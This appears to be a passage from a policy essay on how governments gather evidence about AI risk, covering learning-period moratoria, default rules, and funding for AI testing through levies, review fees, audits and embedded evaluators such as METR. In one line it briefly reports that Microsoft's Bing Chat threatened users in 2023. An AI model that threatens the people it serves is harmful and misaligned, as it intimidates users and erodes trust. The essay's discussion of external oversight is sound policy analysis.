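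Bengio and colleagues also explain why the evidence arrives slowly. Tests before release don't reliably predict what a system will do in use, and developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves. Even for well-documented harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, there is little systematic data on how common they are.

The *International AI Safety Report* mentions two kinds of arrangement that may ease the dilemma. One imposes safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, and the other requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. When evidence is missing, the public bears the risk of an untested system under the first arrangement, whereas the second makes the developer and its customers go without a system that may be harmless.

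Waiting can also change which decision is right. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic. Closing borders is easier to justify before a disease has spread than afterwards, even though officials know less early on. A long study of AI could likewise end with the correct finding that a restriction would no longer work.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes sorting risks by severity and available evidence. It rejects waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms, but defers some other risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. According to the paper, researchers can expect to foresee the deferred risks in time, as long as safety research speeds up alongside capabilities. If that research falls behind, the reason for deferring them no longer holds, so someone outside the company should check the research's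 progress.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Several politicians and researchers have asked for strong evidence before governments impose demanding AI rules. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado has argued for keeping existing rules until researchers understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton think estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI are meaningless, because no past data exist to check them against.

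In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect these statements and reply that too high a standard of evidence makes evidence harder to get. They point out that companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and many of them have worked for AI companies or taken their money.

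A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the launch that destroyed it. If each flight had had a one-in-four chance of failing, there would still have been a 7.5% chance of nine successes in a row.

Casper and colleagues also describe a "deny and delay" playbook that industries used in debates about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Each industry exaggerated scientific doubt and then cited that doubt as a reason to wait. This history shows that companies have a motive to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence about AI is already sufficient. One of the paper's tobacco examples dates from 1965, after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes.

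Casper and colleagues' most useful point is the distinction between *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process regulation*, which limits how they do it, for example by making them register large models or report accidents. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a reporting duty sooner, because the reports would provide evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules and similar measures that would produce evidence. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

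Defenders of evidence-based policy now support much of the same programme. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, track harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also acknowledge that industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks governments to set up reporting that would help researchers. The remaining dispute is mostly about rules that would be hard to reverse, because the defenders still want strong evidence of risk before adopting them.

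Companies may object that reporting is burdensome and leads to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. They add that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow. The first answer is weaker for smaller companies that have made no such promises.

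But process rules can become an indefinite learning phase. A government could receive excellent reports for ten years without deciding anything, unless the reporting law specifies which findings would require a decision.

### Learning periods in practice

Delays presented as time to learn or prepare have differed in who had to follow them and what would end them. The table also includes a company's pledge to pause, to show what can happen when a promise depends on a condition instead of a date.

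| Case | Who was bound | Work meant to fill the time | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on safety rules for people on commercial spacecraft, from 2004 | The federal regulator | Voluntary industry standards | A date, which Congress has kept moving |
| Proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | States and cities | None required | A date |
| Proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, 2026 | States, and large developers through new duties | Audits and government testing | A date, unless Congress renewed it |
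| EU postponement of high-risk duties, 2026 | Nobody, since companies gained time | Technical standards | Fixed dates |
| Anthropic's former pledge to pause | Anthropic | Better safeguards | Adequate safeguards, as judged by Anthropic |

The ban on spaceflight safety rules has the longest record. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making most rules about the safety of people on board commercial spacecraft for eight years, so that a young industry could develop. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* calls this ban the "learning period". Congress has extended it several times, once for only three months, and it now runs until January 2028, about 23 years after it began.

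Supporters of the extensions had a real argument, because there had been few flights to learn from. An official of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation told Aerospace America that it was too early to end the ban because the industry had not made the progress people expected in 2015. Figures from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, show only two commercial space operations with people on board in 2019 and 2020 combined, but 12 in 2023.

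A date was therefore a poor way to end this learning period. Congress could instead have ended it after, say, 30 operations with people on board, a number the industry would have reached in 2023, counting from 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight* (2024), industry groups asked for an extension until the industry was more mature. That reason could justify an extension at any time. In *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, the Alliance for Space Development asked for at least eight more years.

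Spaceflight also has protections that most AI deployment lacks. Operators must tell passengers about the risks in writing, whereas a victim of AI-assisted fraud has not agreed to any risk. The FAA set up an advisory committee in 2023 to start preparing before the ban ended, because it expected to need about five years to write a final rule.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, brought the phrase into AI policy. Thierer (2024) asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium" on burdensome new AI rules. The US Chamber of Commerce later defended the ten-year ban on state laws in similar terms, saying it would give Congress time to develop national rules (Bradley, 2025).

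The proposed moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing many AI laws for ten years (Frazier and Thierer, 2025, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*), but it would not have required Congress to act in that time. It would also have removed a source of evidence, because researchers can compare states that have a rule with states that don't.

Supporters reasonably worried about conflicting laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025. But only 131 of them became law, so companies have to comply with far less than the number of bills suggests.

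The three-year freeze that two members of the House of Representatives proposed in June 2026 was closer to a real learning phase. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI models, but not from regulating how people use them. It would also have given the government's AI testing centre $300 million over three years and made large developers hire independent auditors every six months.

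The freeze and the federal duties to publish and audit would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies would have risked the return of state laws, and safety advocates the loss of the audits, so both would have had a reason to negotiate. But the draft didn't specify what finding would decide the next step, and the easiest compromise might have been to renew everything. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a group of 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze, warning that companies would use it in court to challenge other state laws.

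The EU has postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new starting dates as December 2027 and August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the duties once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. The final law sets only the dates. Fixed dates are harder to postpone quietly than a start that depends on readiness, but legislators have now moved them once. The delay gives companies more time to prepare but isn't a study, because the standards cover how to comply and don't show whether the systems are harmful.

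Anthropic's pledge was the only case in the table with a condition instead of a date. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it wrote that condition itself, judged whether it had met it and was free to change it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports, which may produce more evidence than the old policy did but do not commit the company to stopping.

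Recent events support the first objection more than the opposite one. Colorado also replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado, the EU and Anthropic all loosened limits on AI within a few years of adopting them. Three cases are too few to show that restrictions on AI never last, and an older law with an established agency behind it might be much harder to repeal.

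### What makes an end credible

Setting a deadline for the decision helps, but officials can miss it, so it works better if something happens automatically when they do. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. In May 2026 the review was still stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

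A learning phase also needs a named question and a fixed number of studies. Suppose the regulator in the worked example lets developers repeat the test after a flag and accepts the first clear result. With up to five independent tests, harmful systems pass 67% of the time instead of 20%, and the value of testing falls from 38 to 9.5 before costs. Opponents can exploit the opposite rule, under which a single flag restricts a system. If they can demand up to five tests, 67% of benign systems fail and the value falls to 22.9. The regulator can allow a second test, but it has to decide beforehand how to combine the results.

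The default is the rule that takes effect if nobody acts. It affects whether new evidence appears at all, so the rule that looks better on today's evidence may not be the best choice. If developers hold the data and the default is permission, a developer with bad results can withhold them and wait. The regulator then gets −20, as if it had permitted the systems today. If the default is restriction, developers have to supply the data to get permission, and the regulator can get the full 38.

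If the evidence fails to appear, the default should therefore go against whoever controls it. That favours restriction where developers control the data. The argument is weaker if a government agency runs the tests, because a slow agency could then keep good systems off the market without consequences for itself. In that case the law could permit the systems automatically if the agency missed its deadline, at least where regulators could still withdraw them. In May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a rule that some frontier models would need government clearance before release. Such a rule would make restriction the default, so a deadline for the government's answer would be very important.

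Someone independent also has to judge the evidence. A 2024 article called for evidence-based AI policy, and Casper and colleagues criticise it for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. Undisclosed ties make a finding harder for opponents to accept, even though they don't refute the argument. The auditors in the June 2026 draft would have been licensed and independent, although the companies would have hired them.

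The *International AI Safety Report* offers a partial model. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers, but the writers had full control of the text. The report recommends no policies. A similar panel could judge whether a test had met an agreed standard, and the law could specify what happened next. Politicians would still decide how much harm is acceptable, but would have to do so before knowing the result.

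A legislature determined to change the law can override any of these features, as well as Koh and Sanguanmoo's time-consistent speed limit. But a credible end to the learning phase makes further delay visible and politically harder, because someone has to vote for it and explain why the agreed evidence was not enough.

### Rivals who advance during the study

Rivalry was one reason for Anthropic's change and a common argument for overriding state laws. Bradley warned that China was already showing signs of taking the lead. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump also cited competition with China when he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

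In the worked example, suppose that rivals take some of the benefits of benign systems while the regulator studies the systems under a restriction. At a 0.3 chance of harm, studying first is still better than restricting today unless rivals take more than 58% of those benefits. At a 0.2 chance, it is still better than permitting today unless they take more than 38%. Even in a competitive market, the rivals' share can stay below these thresholds during a short study, but it probably can't during a study with no end.

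The argument also applies more to some measures than to others. A developer that pauses training may lose its lead, but a duty to report accidents takes a few staff and hardly affects the race, so rivalry is a poor reason to reject such a duty.

At most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others, and in a close race nobody has one. If every developer adopted Anthropic's new condition, which makes a company's caution depend on being ahead, none would have to pause when the race was closest and they were most tempted to cut corners. A common rule could solve this problem for companies in one country, but covering companies in other countries would require an agreement between governments.

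Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the world's most pressing problems, wants to slow the AI race while systems are near human level, so that developers have time to test them. He says the companies themselves are asking for this time. He also thinks it entirely possible that China's government is stealing the weights of American models. If so, rushing would give the United States less of a lead than it seems, and better security would protect a learning phase more than faster development would.

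### Congress after the November 2026 elections

By 1 December 2026 the United States still had no federal law that settled the question. The administration had tried to override state laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. While Congress waited, the states kept legislating, so its options were changing along with the technology. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets" for Congress to replace state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

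*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and investigate serious AI incidents.

The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which took over the safety provisions of the June draft. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The version introduced in July would have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would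 let stronger state laws stand. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and the full text was not yet public.

These are mostly process rules, so they would supply evidence but would not set out when to restrict a model. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has proposed a more complete procedure, with mandatory incident reports and government power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Congress would still have to specify who judges that risk and how quickly.

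President Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many votes now. He suggests adding money for the government's AI testing centre to a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill, and using hearings to question company staff under oath.

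He also expects another alarming incident to make politicians much more willing to act, and wants people to draft laws now in preparation. Under this plan, action would follow an incident, so the harm would come first. But a bill prepared in advance could include a deadline, a default and an independent judge, which legislators writing in a hurry might leave out.

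## Who pays for the studies

A deadline and an independent judge achieve nothing if nobody has paid for the tests. A study's EVSI, its cost and the delay determine whether it is worth buying, but not who should pay for it. In the worked example, whose figures are again illustrative, the study costs 5 and has a net value of 29.2. The net value is the same whether taxpayers or developers pay, because it adds up gains and losses to everyone.

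The source of the money matters if it changes the study, for example if testers become more lenient because developers choose and pay them. Each percentage-point drop in the share of harmful systems flagged lowers the study's net value by 0.81, so a drop of just over 6 points would cost society as much as the study itself. If the money arrives late, each extra tenth of the period that the systems stay off the market costs 3.8.

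### Why firms buy too little shared knowledge

Suppose five firms would each gain 4 from a study that costs 5. No firm will buy the study alone, because that firm would lose 1. Yet together they would gain 20, and a levy of 1 on each would pay for the study and leave every firm 3 better off.

The firms could try to agree on this themselves. But if four of them paid 1.25 each, the fifth would gain 4 without paying, while the others gained only 2.75. Each firm would like to be the fifth, and if they all refuse to pay, there is no study. Economists call this *free-riding*. The firms can avoid it by agreeing that the study will go ahead only if all five pay, since a firm that refuses then gets nothing. That might work for five firms that know one another, but such an agreement is much harder with fifty, or when a firm can pretend the study is useless to it.

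Free-riding is less of a problem when each firm benefits mainly from a check on its own equipment. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). It became the first of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. An owner who paid for an inspection learned about his own boiler. By contrast, when an AI developer funds research into how to detect deception in models, its competitors can use the published method too.

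The default rule also affects who is willing to pay for the study. A developer that already sells its systems and bears none of the harm would rather nobody ran the study, but a developer that can't sell until a study clears its system may pay for the whole study itself. Suppose this second developer would earn 25 if it were allowed to sell. The study clears a system with probability 0.62, so it is worth 15.5 to the developer before accounting for the delay, about three times the study's price.

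### Six ways to pay

*Cost recovery* means charging the cost of studies to those who make them necessary or benefit from them. Levies, fees, compulsory audits and data compensation are forms of it, while taxation and philanthropy spread the cost more widely.

| Way of paying | Who bears the cost | What the payer can influence | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers, including those who never use AI | Legislators and ministers set the budget and the priorities | Before the study, if the budget passes in time |
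| Industry levy | Firms above a threshold, and partly their customers | Firms can lobby over the formula or challenge it in court | Before the study, if officials charge for estimated costs |
| Fee per review | The firm that applies, and partly its customers | Firms can bargain over deadlines when the fees come up for renewal | With each application |
| Audit bought by the developer | The developer, and partly its customers | The choice of auditor, often its access, and whether to hire it again | When the developer signs the contract |
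| Compensation from later entrants | The first firm, until others repay part of the cost | The first firm designs the study | After the study |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors choose the questions and the organisations | Whenever donors decide, sometimes within weeks |

A levy fits the five firms best, because it makes everyone who benefits pay and lets the work start without an application. An equal levy is fair only if the firms benefit about equally. If one firm gained 16 and the others 1 each, an equal levy of 1 would leave the four small firms with no net gain, and the large firm would have bought the study anyway. A levy proportional to the gains would charge the large firm 4 and the others 0.25 each, but somebody would have to estimate those gains.

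### Fees for reviewing drugs

The best-studied review fee is the one American drug companies pay to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the late 1980s, the FDA typically took more than two years to approve a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it charge applicants and use the money to hire more reviewers. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

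Reviews became much faster. GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The evidence on safety is less clear. GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had risen slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after. Withdrawals are rare, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

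The deadlines that came with the fees may have done more harm than the fees themselves. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, faster reviews may have been worth the risk. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs.

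Drug companies gained influence over the FDA because the fees they pay it expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates review targets with the industry. The early agreements directed the money to reviews before approval, and until 2002 the FDA could not spend it on monitoring drugs already on sale. An AI regulator that relied on similar fees could have plenty of staff to clear new models and very few to study what the models did afterwards.

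A regulator can charge a fee per review only if developers must submit their models for review. The United States has no general rule that developers must get approval before releasing a model, so there is no application to charge for. Where such a rule exists, the fee can still exclude small firms. The FDA can waive its fee for a small company's first application, and an AI regulator would probably need a similar exemption.

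### Sharing the cost of pesticide data

US pesticide law limits competitors' free-riding on a company's safety studies after the studies are done. A company that registers a new active ingredient has to submit safety data, and for ten years no competitor may rely on those data without its permission. From then until 15 years after the company submitted the data, a competitor may rely on them if it offers compensation. If the two cannot agree on the amount, an arbitrator sets it.

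In the five-firm example, the first firm pays 5 for the study and gains 4. If each later entrant pays it 1, the first firm breaks even with one entrant and is 3 ahead with all four. But it needs the 5 up front and risks nobody following. The competitors may also wait ten years, which is a long time to withhold safety knowledge from them.

This arrangement suits pesticides because two products with the same active ingredient pose much the same risks. AI models from different developers don't share risks in this way, so the results of testing one are of little use in assessing another. Compensation would work better for products built on the same underlying model, or for a shared set of tests that is expensive to create but cheap to rerun.

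The law also covers pesticides that are already on sale. If the Environmental Protection Agency demands new data about one, the companies that sell it can commission a study together and split the cost. The agency can suspend the registration of a company that neither supplies data nor pays its share. The threat of suspension makes the voluntary agreement close to a levy, though the companies still control the practical work.

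### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Union charges very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act. The European Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the services, mainly according to how many EU users each has. It charged about €45 million for 2024 and €58 million for 2025. It collects the money in advance, so it does not have to wait for a company to apply for anything.

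No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income. A company that reports a loss therefore pays nothing, however much supervision it needs, and profitable companies make up the difference. Meta objected to this. A cap based on profit would be an especially poor fit for AI, because a developer can lose money for years while training some of the most capable models.

Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their first payments. The Commission had set its method for counting users in those decisions, but the court held that such an essential part of the calculation belonged in a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the member states can object to. The court kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake, and it left the fee itself intact.

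### Public budgets for testing AI

Taxpayers fund most government testing of AI. Britain spends more than the other country compared here. The British government planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, according to its science and technology department (DSIT, 2025). The department describes this as enough to maintain current operations. Inflation will reduce what a flat budget can buy, and testing is likely to become more expensive as models take on longer tasks.

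The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has far less. Its allocation for the 2026 fiscal year is $10 million, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to a letter from House members published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The full $10 million may not be guaranteed, since Federal Budget IQ quotes the official explanation of the budget as providing "up to" that amount.

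*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026), a June presentation by two NIST officials, puts the centre's current funding at $11 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $28 million. The British budget of £60 million is worth $80 million (at about $1.33 to the pound), roughly seven times the current American figure and nearly three times the request. The same request would have cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million, so the administration treated AI testing as a priority. Even so, $28 million is only a third of the minimum the Institute for Progress wants.

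Governments also influence what they pay for. Under the request, the centre would test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but Gates and Szakal also list the global adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors among the aims of the extra money. A centre with both jobs might hesitate to publish unfavourable results about an American model. Separating the testing budget from the promotion budget would reduce that conflict.

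Public money can't buy everything a tester needs. The New York Times reports that the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, but has no regulatory power and gets no information about how developers train their top models. It can pay staff other than senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, while AI companies have offered some of them packages worth millions of dollars. Ian Hogarth, one of its founders, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. A larger budget would help with salaries, but the institute can test unreleased models only if a law gives it access or the developer consents.

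### State charges on developers

New York and Illinois have both chosen an industry levy to pay for their new AI laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering it. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that does not pay may owe a civil penalty as well as the unpaid amount.

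The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar charge. It requires the state's emergency management agency to estimate its costs for the current year and add any deficit from earlier years. The agency can therefore collect money before spending it and recover any shortfall later if its estimate was too low.

Neither law sets an amount or a method for working out each developer's share. Suppose an office costs $10 million a year and regulates two developers, one with revenue of $1 billion and the other with $19 billion. Equal shares would be $5 million each, while shares proportional to revenue would be $0.5 million and $9.5 million. The 2025 ruling on the EU's fee is a good reason to settle the formula in a proper regulation before sending the first bill, although the ruling was based on European law and doesn't bind American courts. New York's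 office already has the power to make such rules.

The charges pay mainly for officials to administer reports and registrations, and neither law creates a programme of government tests. New York has set up a separate centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' safety plans. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. That is five times CAISI's annual budget, but it is not a yearly sum.

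A levy could also pay for the tests themselves. Five developers that only just exceeded New York's revenue threshold could cover the $28 million requested for the American testing centre with about 1.1% of their revenue, and the share would be negligible for larger companies.

### Audits that developers buy

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each developer must hire and pay an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the auditor's findings. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents.

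But the developer still chooses the auditor. An auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's payment is fixed. The law doesn't require developers to change auditors after a few years, and it has no specific rule about auditors doing consulting work for the developers they audit. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

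Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire environmental auditors. Under the ordinary system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

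The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure than an AI model is to judge, so errors are easier to catch. Still, the result suggests that who selects the auditor and who checks the work matter as much as where the money comes from. For example, the polluting industry could have paid into the central fund without choosing the auditors.

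Illinois requires developers to publish a summary of each audit and a redacted report, but according to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The audit checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework and the law's publication rules, but it does not have to test a model. A developer with a harmful system could therefore pass every year, so the audits are of little use in deciding whether to permit a system, although they may make the developer's own tests more trustworthy.

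New York may follow Illinois. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill that would add annual outside safety audits to New York's law. The bill's sponsors could avoid the main weakness of the Illinois system by having the state office assign the auditors and recover their fees through the existing charge.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Trump and the largest American developers then endorsed independent evaluation in a voluntary accord. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money was, as always, the problem.

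Anthropic's first large arrangement with outside evaluators avoids direct payment. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees would work in its offices, with company equipment and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR relies on donations and says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. In August it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

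That is more than six times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. Philanthropists supplied the money before any legislature did, but they can stop giving at any time and have no duty to support the evaluations the public most needs. Some critics also doubt METR's independence because former employees of AI companies work there and some of its donors have links to the effective altruism movement. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. These ties do not prove bias, though METR could answer part of the criticism by publishing how much each donor gave.

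The companies also give METR access to their models and free use of them for testing. A developer that disliked METR's findings could withdraw both without affecting METR's cash funding. Anthropic could likewise withdraw the desks and laptops it provides, which are in some tension with a rule against operational dependence.

Commercial evaluators raise the question of payment more directly. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty presumably expects to be paid, most likely by Anthropic. OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with its assessors.

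An evaluator's right to publish can matter more than its fee. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared leaks to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. METR's final terms are much freer. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, such as customer data, but cannot block a report, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the removals go too far.

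Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels. METR was the only organisation at the highest level, while those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. An evaluator that hopes to move up may be reluctant to annoy the company, even if somebody else pays its staff.

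Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, and no funding arrangement can replace that information.

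Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The two differ in payment and power. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, charges the banks a compulsory fee, but it employs the examiners, decides where to send them and can order a bank to change its conduct. Banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, but it chose METR, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement.
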